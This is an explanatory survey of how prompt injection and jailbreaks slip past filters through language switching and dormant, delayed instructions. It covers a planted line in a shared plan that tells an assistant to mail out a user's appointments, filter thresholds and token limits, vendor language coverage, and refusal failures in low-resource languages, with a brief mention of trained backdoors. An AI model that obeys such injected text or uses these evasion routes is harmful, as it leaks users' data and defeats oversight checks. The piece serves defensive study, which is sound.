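# Multilingual and delayed-activation prompt injection: why filters miss language switching and dormant instructions

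## Prompt injection and the points where it is checked

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that reads text and continues it. An attacker places instructions in the model's input, and the model follows them although neither the user nor the operator (the organisation that runs the service) gave them. This is possible because the operator's standing instructions, the user's question, a retrieved web page and last week's notes all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Nothing in the sequence reliably marks which parts the model should follow, so operators add checks around the model. Instructions can get past these checks if they are written in a language the checks handle badly or if they lie dormant until some later event.

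MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *LLM Prompt Injection* distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In direct injection, the attacker types the injected text into the model's prompt. In indirect injection, the model takes in the text from another source, such as an email or a web page, during its normal work.

A user might ask an assistant to summarize a shared project plan that a dozen people can edit. The assistant can also send mail and edit the user's calendar. One of the plan's editors has added a sentence telling the assistant to mail the user's appointments to an outside address. If the assistant sends the mail, the indirect injection has worked. The user asked for nothing unusual and may never see the added sentence.

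### Injection and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a user's request phrased to get help the model was trained to refuse. The user is therefore the attacker, rather than the victim as in the project plan. A jailbreak usually concerns a forbidden subject, while an injected instruction may ask for something ordinary. Mailing a list of appointments is harmless when the user wants it, but it is an attack when someone else wrote the request without the user's consent.

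The catalogues do not clearly separate prompt injection from jailbreaks. MITRE's entry on direct injection, *Direct*, includes a user who misuses the model to generate harmful content, which is a jailbreak by the definition above. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) does separate them, and two older results that it relays show why, because they measure different failures and neither predicts the other. In AgentHarm, a test of agents (models that act through tools), GPT-4o completed 48 to 55 percent of harmful tasks that a user openly requested, and 73 percent with jailbreak templates. In InjecAgent, where the hostile text arrives through a tool, GPT-4 was vulnerable 24 to 47 percent of the time.

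Most experiments on language test jailbreaks. Researchers translate harmful requests into several languages and count how often a filter misses them or a model complies. The results show whether a defence recognises the same content in another language, which is relevant to injection because an injected instruction can exploit any gap too. They do not show whether a model will treat a Swahili sentence in an English document as an order, or whether it will then use its tools correctly. Tests that set attackers against working agents, as a public competition did in 2026, are closer to the project plan case.

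### The checks between a document and an action

An input filter may check the project plan before it reaches the model. A filter is a separate classifier that scores text going into or out of a model and blocks whatever scores above a threshold. In the simplest setup, the filter receives only the document, without the user's request or any information about the tools the assistant can use.

If the filter lets the document through, the next defence is the model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and ignore instructions in untrusted content. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that such training should lead the model to trust the developer's instructions most, then the operator's, then the user's, and text from the environment least. The project plan is text from the environment. In practice, most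 agents treat such text as highly trusted, which Chu calls "principal trust inversion" and regards as the root of indirect injection. Chu also points out that developers do this safety training on single-turn exchanges, which are quite unlike an agent's long chain of steps.

If the model takes the sentence as an order, it still cannot send mail by itself. It writes a tool call, a structured request with a recipient and a body, which ordinary software carries out. That software can check permissions first. The rule may be fixed. For example, an assistant that only summarises needs no mail tool, so a careful operator will not give it one (security engineers call this least privilege). The rule may also depend on what the model is processing. MITRE's *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions* describes agents that block particular tools during any turn in which untrusted data is in the model's context,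 the text available to it when it responds. Such a rule does not depend on the document's wording, so it applies whatever language the document is in.

An output check examines the model's answer to the user and its draft of the email. It might catch a list of appointments being sent to an unknown address. The check has to run before the tool sends the email. With a chatbot, software can still withhold a harmful sentence after the model has written it, but as Li and colleagues observe, nobody can "unfilter" an email that has gone out.

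The last check is user confirmation. The software shows the draft to the user, the only person who knows what they wanted, and waits for approval. This requires attention, and a user who approves twenty drafts a day may approve some without reading them. The check also depends on what the screen shows, since a small change to a calendar entry may be harder to notice than an email to a stranger.

Few products are likely to have all five checks, or equally good ones. Chu gives a formal argument for having several. If an attack leaves no trace in the data a detector reads, the detector is no more likely to raise an alarm than it would be without the attack. This is close to true by definition, because the premise rules out any trace. Real attacks often leave one, but the argument is still useful because a reviewer can ask of any defence what data the check receives and whether the attack has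 to appear there.

### What one score can settle

The input filter is the plainest example of a single-point check, a defence that judges text once, at one stage, and does not look again when the text later has an effect. At time t0 the filter gives a text x the score s(x). It blocks x if

s(x) ≥ θ,

where θ is a threshold that the operator has chosen. The harm is an action a at a later time t1. The model M chooses that action from everything then in its context, C(t1):

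a = M(C(t1)).

C(t1) includes the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, tool results, other documents, any stored notes, and x if it is still there. (Most models pick their words partly at random, so M actually gives each possible action a probability.) The filter's decision depends only on x, but the harm depends on C(t1). Relying on the filter therefore requires two assumptions, one about language and one about time.

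The language assumption is that a text and its faithful translation should get about the same score s, or at least fall on the same side of θ. In an invented example, θ is 0.8, and the sentence in the project plan scores 0.93 in English and 0.41 in Yoruba. The filter stops the English version and passes the Yoruba one, though both contain the same instruction to send mail. Lowering θ to 0.4 would catch the Yoruba sentence, but the filter would then also block every harmless text that scores 0.4 or more. A filter trained on little Yoruba text can also make the opposite error and give high scores to anything written in Yoruba. Yoruba is a low-resource language, meaning that little text is available for training, however many people speak it.

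The timing assumption is that reading x at t0 is enough to determine whether harm will follow. This is nearly true for some attacks, such as a request to send private appointments to an outside address, which looks bad on any reading. Other attacks spread the evidence across several pieces of text. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, gives the example of a job applicant who splits a hostile prompt across a résumé. Together, the pieces push the model towards a favourable verdict, but a filter that scores each piece separately may not flag any of them.

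Delayed activation spreads the evidence of an injection over time, because the injected instruction takes effect only after a later condition is met, such as a reply, a date or a related task. The sentence in the project plan could have no effect during the summary and trigger an action two messages later. According to MITRE, attackers use this delay because a tool lock that lasts for one turn has ended by the time the instruction applies. The permission check then fails for the same reason as the filter, which is that it runs only once.

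Chu classifies attacks by the length of this gap between planting and effect:

- **T1:** no gap. The payload and the harm fall within one call to the model. Chu places all classical injections and jailbreaks here, and most existing defences aim at this class.
- **T2:** the gap ends within the session.
- **T3:** the gap crosses from one session to another, by way of stored memories.
- **T4:** session boundaries do not limit the gap, either because the payload sits in the model's weights or because there is no distinct payload, only a slow drift in behaviour.

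Fixing one assumption does not fix the other. A filter that scored text perfectly in every language would still check the project plan only once, and rerunning an English-trained filter at every turn would repeat the same mistake.

### Measuring a check

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a team runs 100 injected documents ten times each, and the assistant sends the unwanted mail in 50 of the 1,000 runs, at least once for 40 of the documents. The rate is 5 percent per run and 40 percent per document. An attacker who can try repeatedly cares about the per-document rate. Studies also define success differently. One may count any attempt by the model to call the mail tool, while another may count only mail that is actually sent.

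A model's good rank on a test of harmful requests is weak evidence about how it will handle a hostile document. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found little agreement among the rankings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.10. Some disagreement is expected because the benchmarks cover different risks, including direct misuse and indirect injection.

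The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a filter wrongly blocks. Because nearly all documents are harmless, even a low rate can mean that most blocked documents are harmless. Suppose the assistant's operator processes 10,000 documents a day, ten of which carry an injection. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the filter blocks about 100 harmless documents and at most ten hostile ones. The operator then has a reason to raise θ, but each increase lets more attacks through. In a multilingual service, a low overall rate can also hide a high rate in one language, since a filter may block very little harmless English text and a great deal of harmless Yoruba text.

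Both rates depend on who is attacking. Testing a filter on a fixed list of known attacks measures how well it works against people who don't know about it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, and it usually succeeds more often. HackerDNA, a company that sells security training, reports in its *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* that OWASP opens its current guidance on prompt injection by conceding that no reliable prevention exists. The company adds that input filters are less effective against adaptive attackers. This is a vendor's reading of the guidance, but it fits the way injection works. Programmers defeated the comparable attack on databases by passing data separately from commands, and language models have no equivalent separation.

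### Dormant text and trained backdoors

A dormant instruction in a document resembles a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds). Both stay inactive until some condition is met, but anyone who suspects the project plan can open it, find the sentence and delete it, while a backdoor has no such sentence. Chu notes that a payload in stored memory leaves a record that an audit can discover, unlike one in the weights. Chu also cites experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety fine-tuning failed to remove triggers that the researchers had trained into models.

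To plant a backdoor, an attacker also needs access to the training data or a component that the developer uses, whereas planting an injection in the project plan takes only edit rights. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* accordingly groups prompt injection with attacks that work by crafting inputs to a system already in use. Li and colleagues, however, use "persistent backdoors" for triggers placed in an agent's memory. Those triggers are stored text, so they belong with dormant instructions.

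### Names in the OWASP and MITRE catalogues

Security teams mostly report these attacks using names from two catalogues, OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications and MITRE's *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). OWASP (2026) published the current edition of the Top 10 in August 2026. *ATLAS* (2026) gives each technique an identifier.

| Catalogue entry | What it covers | Language or delay |
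|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM01:2025, scenario 9 | "Multilingual/Obfuscated Attack" | Language, alongside other disguises |
| ATLAS AML.T0054, LLM Jailbreak | Getting a model to override its safety behaviour | Language: lists translation as one strategy |
| ATLAS AML.T0068, LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Hiding injections in invisible text, images, metadata or encodings | Neither |
| ATLAS AML.T0051.002, Triggered | Injection set off by a user action or an event | Delay |
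| ATLAS AML.T0094, Delay Execution of LLM Instructions | Instructions to follow on a future event | Delay |
| ATLAS AML.T0080, AI Agent Context Poisoning | Lasting changes through stored memory or a chat thread | Delay |

ATLAS mentions translation under jailbreaks but not in its entry on disguising injections. The experiments have the same imbalance. A team that builds its tests from that entry alone would try encoded text but might never try another language. Delayed instructions, by contrast, fall under three overlapping entries. An instruction in the project plan that takes effect at the user's next message fits both Triggered, which MITRE added in November 2025, and Delay Execution. If the assistant also saves the instruction to its notes, Context Poisoning applies as well.

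According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, the prompt injection entry in OWASP's new edition now extends to instructions that persist in memory, which can take effect later. A separate OWASP list, first published in December 2025, covers models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions, so both lists apply to an assistant with mail and a calendar.

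Prompt injection kept first place in OWASP's 2026 ranking, which gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote of practitioners and one quarter to 7,714 recorded incidents. Invicti reports that the incidents alone would have put it outside the top ten. OWASP attributes this to defences that stop many attacks before they become incidents. Unnoticed attacks would also keep the number of recorded incidents low, and an instruction that acts weeks after it arrived is hard to trace to the document that carried it.

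## Why filters trained mostly on English miss other languages

Using one filter for several languages assumes that a text and its translation get about the same score. The filter splits the text into tokens, turns the tokens into a vector (a list of numbers that represents the whole text), computes a score from the vector and compares the score with a threshold. A change of language can affect every step. Prompt Guard 2, a pair of small filters from Meta that label a text "benign" or "malicious", is a useful example because Meta has published how it built them. The larger filter has 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the smaller has 22 million.

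### Tokens

A tokeniser splits text into tokens using a fixed list of word fragments. Its developers compile the list from a large body of writing, giving frequent strings their own tokens. When most of that writing is English, a common English word is usually a single token, while a word in Burmese or Amharic may be split into many short pieces. The filter's training data then contains fewer examples of each piece, and a piece one or two letters long carries little meaning by itself.

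The longer sequence also takes up more of the filter's window. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, both Prompt Guard 2 models accept up to 512 tokens, and developers should split longer texts into segments and scan each one. Suppose a page of English takes 450 tokens and the same page in Burmese takes 1,400. The English page fits in one segment, but the Burmese page needs three, and a cut may fall in the middle of an injected sentence, so that no segment contains the whole instruction. Overlapping the segments reduces this risk but requires more scans.

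Commercial services have token limits too. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, injection detection in Model Armor, Google's filtering service, had a limit of 10,000 tokens in July 2025. If a longer text produced no match, the service reported that it had skipped detection. Software that let skipped texts through would have admitted some long documents without a full check. A document reaches the limit sooner in a language that needs more tokens for the same content. Google raised the limit to 65,536 tokens in August 2026, so the problem now affects only very long documents.

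### Vectors

An encoder, a small language model that processes the whole text at once, turns the tokens into a vector. Developers train the filter on texts labelled as attacks or harmless, adjusting its parameters until a boundary separates the two groups. The examples determine the boundary only near their own vectors. If Tamil texts produce vectors far from every training example, the boundary's position there is nearly arbitrary, and the filter may classify a Tamil attack as harmless.

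In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) four open language models on English jailbreaks and harmless prompts. They then plotted such vectors for prompts in English and ten low-resource languages, including Bengali, Tamil, Burmese and Swahili. The prompts formed eleven separate clusters, one for each language. Plots of this kind flatten many dimensions into two and can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, so the detection results are better evidence.

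The same team trained its own detector, MLJailDe, on English prompts alone, then tested it on 30 jailbreaks and 30 harmless prompts in each of the eleven languages. The detector caught 35 of the 330 jailbreaks, a recall of 10.6 percent. Thirty of the 330 were in English, so if it caught all of those, it caught only five of the 300 translations. It flagged just one harmless prompt, so it classified nearly everything outside English as harmless. With translated examples in the training data, recall rose to 97.3 percent.

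An ordinary fine-tune of the same encoder on the same English prompts caught 47.3 percent. MLJailDe's training adds an objective that pulls examples of the same class together. With only English examples, the cluster of attacks may have become so compact that translations fell outside it. This explanation is a guess, but the difference is large for two filters with the same encoder and English data.

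What developers train a filter to recognise also matters. Prompt Guard 2 flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped an "injection" label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, because it found the category too broad to be useful. The narrower category depends more on phrasing, which translation changes. The sentence in the project plan contains no explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, so it might pass even in English.

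### Scores and thresholds

An operator usually sets a filter's threshold by scoring a sample of harmless texts and choosing an acceptable false-positive rate. If the sample is English, that rate holds for English. Texts in another language may all score lower by about the same amount, in which case a lower threshold for that language would restore the original performance. But if the scores of attacks and harmless texts overlap, no threshold separates them well.

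A common measure of overlap is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. On Meta's private test, the 86M model's AUC was .998 in English and .995 on multilingual text, while the 22M model's fell from .995 to .942. Meta attributes the larger drop to the 22M model's encoder, which, unlike the 86M model's, has no version pretrained on many languages. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends the smaller model for developers with limited computing resources who handle only English. An operator who chooses it for speed and later opens the service to speakers of other languages will get worse detection in those languages.

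The AUC does not tell an operator how many attacks a filter catches at a usable false-positive rate. Meta gives that figure for English only. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the 86M model caught 97.5 percent of attacks and the 22M model 88.7 percent. A rough estimate for other languages is possible if the scores of attacks and of harmless texts follow two bell curves of equal width. In that case

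recall = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) + Φ⁻¹(FPR)),

where FPR is the false-positive rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For the 22M model's multilingual AUC of .942 and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the formula gives a recall of about 46 percent.

The formula works well for the same model in English, where it predicts 91 percent against the measured 88.7. For the first Prompt Guard, which had an English AUC of .987, it predicts 79 percent, but Meta measured 21.2. The 46 percent estimate is therefore rough, but the older model shows that detection can be very poor even when the AUC is high. The estimate also assumes that the operator resets the threshold for multilingual text. If the threshold was set on English text, the recall and false-positive rate could both differ.

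### The cost of a lower threshold

In an invented example, a service processes 100,000 documents in a language that its filter handles poorly. Of these, 100 carry an attack and 99,900 are clean. At the original threshold, the filter stops 40 attacks and blocks 1,998 clean documents, a false-positive rate of 2 percent. After the operator lowers the threshold, the filter stops 80 attacks but blocks 14,985 clean documents, a false-positive rate of 15 percent.

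For each additional attack it stops, the filter also blocks about 325 more clean documents. A reviewer checking the blocked documents would find one attack in about 51 at the first threshold and one in about 188 at the second. Under the bell-curve assumption, the filter would have an AUC of about .90, so it is not an extremely bad filter.

In Model Armor, the operator makes this choice by picking one of three confidence levels. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the most sensitive level flags anything with a slight indication of a violation and carries a high risk of false positives. Google advises operators to start with one of the two less sensitive levels. That advice is sensible for English, but if attacks in Swahili get low scores, those levels will let them through.

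The operator could lower the threshold for Swahili documents alone, but at the rates in the example the filter would then block 15 percent of the harmless ones. Setting the threshold properly for each language also requires labelled texts in that language, which are hard to get for low-resource languages.

### Llama Guard in Southeast Asian languages

Content filters look for harmful subjects rather than attempts to override instructions, and they miss more harmful content in other languages than in English. In *SEALGuard*, Shan and Yang (2025) tested two sizes of Llama Guard 3, Meta's content filter, and OpenAI's Moderation service. They used Google Translate to translate about 8,000 harmful English prompts into Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Burmese and Tagalog. They also tested jailbreaks that used role-play, ciphers and similar disguises.

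| Share of harmful prompts caught | Plain prompts, English | Plain prompts, nine other languages | Jailbreaks, English and the nine others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | 58.78% | 49.63% | 41.02% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.74% | 29.4% | 21.91% |
| Llama Guard 1B | 45% | 45% | 45% |

In one of the study's headline results, Llama Guard 8B's score fell from 58.78 percent on plain English prompts to 41.02 percent on jailbreaks in ten languages. The language and the disguise both changed between the two sets, and so did the underlying requests, because Shan and Yang drew the jailbreaks from four other collections. The result shows that Llama Guard caught fewer disguised multilingual requests than plain English ones, but not how much of the drop comes from language. A separate figure for English jailbreaks would help only partly, since one of the nine disguises is itself a translation into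 Zulu.

The fall from 58.78 to 49.63 percent is better evidence about language, because only the language of the requests differs. Some of those nine points may be due to bad translation, since a request that Google Translate garbled may no longer look harmful to anyone. OpenAI's service lost about 30 points on the same prompts. According to Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard*, Meta trained Llama Guard 3 for eight languages. Only one of those eight, Thai, is among Shan and Yang's nine.

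Llama Guard 1B caught 45 percent of harmful prompts in every condition. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that really were harmful, was 36 percent, the same as the share of harmful prompts in the whole test set. A filter that flagged prompts at random would have the same precision. These figures imply that the 1B model also flagged about 46 percent of the harmless prompts. Its detection rate didn't fall in other languages because, on this test, it could hardly tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in any language.

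Shan and Yang also built a filter from SeaLLM, a language model trained on Southeast Asian languages. Without further training it caught only 15 percent of the harmful prompts, so being able to process a language was not enough to detect harmful prompts in it. After training on labelled prompts in all ten languages it caught 97 percent. But the training and test prompts came from the same collections, so the rate would probably be lower on other kinds of attacks.

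### Fourteen detectors in eleven languages

In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues compared MLJailDe, which was trained on multilingual data, with 14 other detectors on the same test of 330 jailbreaks and 330 harmless prompts. The table groups the detectors by type and combines results from all eleven languages. The last column is calculated from their reported precision and recall.

| Type of detector | Detectors | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
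|---|---|---|---|
| General models asked for a verdict | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92–100% | 9–23% |
| Open models fine-tuned on English | Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 | 14–40% | 9–14% |
| Dedicated classifiers | DeBERTa fine-tuned on English, Prompt Guard 2 86M, OpenAI Moderation | 28–53% | 1.5–3% |
| Defences built around a general model | SelfReminder, SelfDefend | 65–76% | 2–48% |
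| Analysis of a model's internal activity | JBShield | 58% | 70% |
| Classifier trained on eleven languages | MLJailDe | 97% | 0.3% |

The general models performed about equally well in every language, but most of the others did well in English and much worse in the low-resource languages. Javanese was generally the easiest of the ten. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data contained more Javanese or because Javanese resembles better-resourced languages. With 30 attacks per language, each attack counts for 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between languages mean little.

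Size alone does not explain why the general models did better. Qwen3, with 14 billion parameters, caught only 36 percent after fine-tuning on 540 English prompts, but 94 percent after Jiang and colleagues added translated prompts to its training data. The same addition left Qwen2.5 at 35 percent, possibly because its original training included too little text in these languages for the translated prompts to help.

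Prompt Guard 2 86M caught 52.7 percent of the attacks, despite Meta's reported multilingual AUC of .995, because Meta evaluated the model in English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, which include none of the ten low-resource languages. When Jiang and colleagues rebuilt MLJailDe on mDeBERTa, the multilingual encoder that Prompt Guard 2 86M also uses, it caught every attack. The encoder can evidently represent these languages, so Prompt Guard most likely lacks training examples of attacks in them. However, MLJailDe had the advantage of training on prompts from the same dataset as the test.

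Translation can also make an attack stop working. Jiang and colleagues removed translated jailbreaks from their training data that no longer got a harmful answer from a model. English ended up with 21.8 percent of the jailbreak examples, and no other language had more than 9 percent. The researchers checked the test translations for accuracy, but an accurate translation may still fail as an attack. Some of the jailbreaks that detectors missed may therefore have been harmless.

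The general models would be slow filters and would block many harmless documents. GPT-5 flagged about 9 percent of the harmless prompts, a rate that would block about 9,100 clean documents in the invented service above to stop at most 100 attacks. It also took around 14 seconds per prompt, while Prompt Guard processed more than six prompts a second. Operators therefore tend to put a small filter in front of a large model, but according to published theory, a filter much weaker than the model it guards is limited in what it can detect. A general model that correctly flags an attack may still fail to refuse it on its own, since models also refuse less reliably in some languages.

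### Languages that vendors support

Vendors are fairly open about which languages their filters cover. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, the documentation for its injection filter, warns that the filter may work "with varying quality" in languages outside the tested list, and Google gives a similar warning. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls the filters "ineffective" in unsupported languages and strongly recommends that customers test the languages they intend to use. NVIDIA lists supported languages for a safety filter it built on Meta's Llama 3.1.

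| Vendor and filter | Languages |
|---|---|
| Meta, Prompt Guard 2 | Evaluated in eight: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai |
| Microsoft, Prompt Shields | Trained and tested on eight: Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish |
| Google Cloud, Model Armor | Tested in nine: the same eight as Microsoft, and Korean |
| NVIDIA, Llama-based safety filter | Supports nine: Arabic, English, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Mandarin, Spanish, Thai |
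| AWS, Bedrock Guardrails, Standard tier | 84 entries for prompt attacks, counting script variants; tuned for 17 |

Language coverage has grown quickly. An earlier edition of Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* supported only English. In December 2024, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports additional languages* announced the addition of French and Spanish. Six months later, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) announced a new Standard tier with support for up to 60 languages. The older Classic tier still supports only three. But Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4, the successor to the filter that Shan and Yang tested, as optimised for English text and leaves developers to test other languages.

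"Supported" can mean different things even within one product. AWS has tested the underlying models without tuning them for most of its languages, including all ten of Jiang and colleagues' low-resource languages. AWS also keeps a separate language list for each function. Amharic, Hausa, Lao and Zulu are on the list for denied topics, a function that blocks subjects the operator chooses, but not on the list for prompt attacks. A customer who checks the wrong list could believe that the injection filter covers Zulu. Yoruba is on neither list, and none of the other four vendors names it.

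A service can also fail to identify a text's language before it scores the text. Operators have to switch on multi-language detection in Model Armor. Until February 27, 2026, Model Armor skipped a request if it detected a different language from the one the operator stated, so a Swahili document labelled as English could pass without a score. It now evaluates the text in the stated language without trying to detect the language itself. Mislabelled documents are no longer skipped, but an operator who labels all traffic as English will have Swahili documents evaluated as English, and a document that mixes the two has no single correct label.

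## Why a model's own refusals weaken in some languages

If a filter passes a harmful request written in Yoruba, the model may still refuse it. Whether it does depends on two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text in many languages. Developers then train it for safety, often using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for answers people prefer. This safety training is mostly in English.

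The result can be mismatched generalisation, in which a model's abilities extend to kinds of text that its safety training did not cover. The model can then understand and answer a request that it has not learned to refuse. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, took the term from earlier jailbreak research and applied it to languages. If they are right, the riskiest languages are those a model knows well enough to answer usefully in, but in which it has had little safety training. A language the model barely knows should be less risky.

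Like most tests of filters, the experiments below use openly harmful requests rather than injected instructions. But developers also use fine-tuning to teach models to ignore instructions in documents, so the same mismatch could arise in that training.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 15 harmful English prompts written to get past safety training and translated them into 30 languages with Google Translate. They sent the translations to ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-3.5 Turbo. They ranked the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers use for pretraining. Languages above 1 percent were high-resource and those below 0.1 percent were low-resource. The average share of unsafe answers rose from about 11 percent to 55 percent as the languages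 became lower-resource.

The 55 percent figure comes from only 15 prompts, all of them difficult. For a larger test, the team added 300 prompts from a collection of people's attempts to provoke harmful answers, and native speakers translated all 315 into nine languages.

| Unsafe answers | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese (high-resource) | 4.34% | 3.60% |
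| Arabic, Korean, Thai (medium-resource) | 11.32% | 4.13% |
| Bengali, Swahili, Javanese (low-resource) | 14.92% | 10.16% |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer in at least one language | 44.76% | 27.30% |

Both models gave unsafe answers about three times as often in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones. For ChatGPT, much of the low-resource average comes from Bengali, where 28.25 percent of answers were unsafe. Swahili and Javanese must have averaged about 8 percent, below the medium-resource figure, so a language's share of the web only roughly predicts its risk. Bengali has some 285 million native speakers, so the failure affects ordinary users as well as people trying to get around the safety training.

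Deng and colleagues also put a well-known English jailbreak in front of each prompt. ChatGPT then gave unsafe answers to 72 percent of the English prompts and 81 percent of the translated ones. A language's resource level made little difference, possibly because the jailbreak had such a strong effect.

Yong and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard English collection, both in English and in Google translations into 12 other languages. They translated the answers back into English and labelled them by hand. English requests succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. The headline success rate for low-resource languages was 79 percent, but this counts a request as successful if it worked in any of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani. The rates for those four languages individually ranged from 16 to 53 percent. None of the eight better-resourced languages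 exceeded 14 percent.

### More harmful answers, fewer relevant ones

A request in a low-resource language can also fail because the model does not understand it. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, measured this separately. They translated harmful prompts with an open translation model, sent them to GPT-4 and had GPT-4 sort the answers into harmful, harmless (a refusal) and irrelevant. They then calculated two rates:

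harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

following rate = 1 − irrelevant / all answers

In nine high-resource languages the harmful rate was at most 2 percent, and the following rate was at least 98 percent. In nine low-resource languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Maori and Urdu, the harmful rate was 25 to 38 percent, but the following rate fell to between 65 and 82 percent.

These two effects work against each other, because the share of all answers that are harmful is the product of the two rates. In Igbo, the harmful rate was 38 percent and the following rate was 72 percent, so about 27 percent of all answers were harmful. If GPT-4 had learned better Igbo without learning to refuse in it, that share could have risen towards 38 percent.

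Yong and colleagues' results look different when the harmful rate is calculated from their labels, as in the last column here.

| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% | 49% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% | 47% |

GPT-4 refused only 5 percent of the Hmong requests. Attacks in Hmong still succeeded much less often than attacks in Zulu because GPT-4 failed to give a clear answer to two-thirds of the Hmong requests. It often identified the language or translated the request instead of answering it.

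Adding translated safety examples only partly corrects weak refusals in low-resource languages. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on safety examples in ten languages. Its rate of harmful responses fell from 77 to 57 percent in high-resource languages, but only from 80 to 71 percent in low-resource ones. RLHF with translated data lowered the low-resource rate by only about two points. Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to pretraining, in which the model saw too little text in these languages. Machine translation into Kamba or Igbo may also have produced poor safety examples.

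### The reward gap

Later work had more success with translated examples. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, started by measuring how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one in each language. For a harmful question x with a safe answer y_s and an unsafe answer y_u, all in language t, the reward gap is

RG_t = (1/|y_s|) · log π(y_s | x) − (1/|y_u|) · log π(y_u | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer y, and |y| is the number of tokens in it. Longer texts are always less probable, so dividing by length keeps a short refusal from scoring well just because it is short. A gap of 1.58 means that a token of the safe answer is, on average, about 4.9 times as probable as a token of the unsafe one. At 0.04 the two are almost equally probable.

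The team translated 100 question-and-answer sets with Google Translate and calculated the gap for three open models. It also asked the models the questions and recorded the attack success rate, here the share of questions the models did not properly refuse. Each cell gives the gap, then the success rate.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
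| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.58 / 9% | 0.36 / 22% | 0.60 / 15% | 0.29 / 50% | 0.04 / 55% | 0.05 / 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.32 / 0% | 0.69 / 9% | 0.76 / 4% | 0.44 / 14% | 0.42 / 24% | 0.41 / 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.87 / 13% | 1.81 / 9% | 0.78 / 20% | 0.69 / 21% | 0.14 / 69% | 0.20 / 98% |

Within each model, a smaller gap generally goes with more successful attacks. The relation is weaker across models. In Arabic, for example, Gemma and Qwen both had a gap of just under 0.8, but Gemma failed 4 percent of the time and Qwen 20 percent.

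A small gap does not show why a model fails. A model that handles Swahili poorly would give both answers similar probabilities, and so would one that handles it well but has no preference for safe answers. Tokenisation may also shrink the gap. If a language needs three times as many tokens for the same two answers, the same overall preference is divided among more tokens, so the average per token is smaller.

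Zhao and colleagues then trained each model to bring its gap in other languages closer to its gap in English, using 100 examples per language. On Deng and colleagues' prompts, the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 fell from 50 to 12 percent in Bengali and from 38 to 11 percent in Swahili. Training on the same examples with a standard method lowered the rate to 23 percent in Bengali but only to 37 percent in Swahili. Llama 3.1 had evidently learned enough Swahili in pretraining for a small amount of safety training to work, but the result depended heavily on the method.

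### The refusal direction

Other researchers have looked for the cause in a model's activations, the vectors that each layer computes from the text. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and take the difference between the mean activations:

r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

They calculate the vector r at several layers and at positions near the end of the prompt. The refusal direction is the r whose removal reduces refusals most. Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024, working in English, that a model largely stops refusing when researchers remove this direction from its activations.

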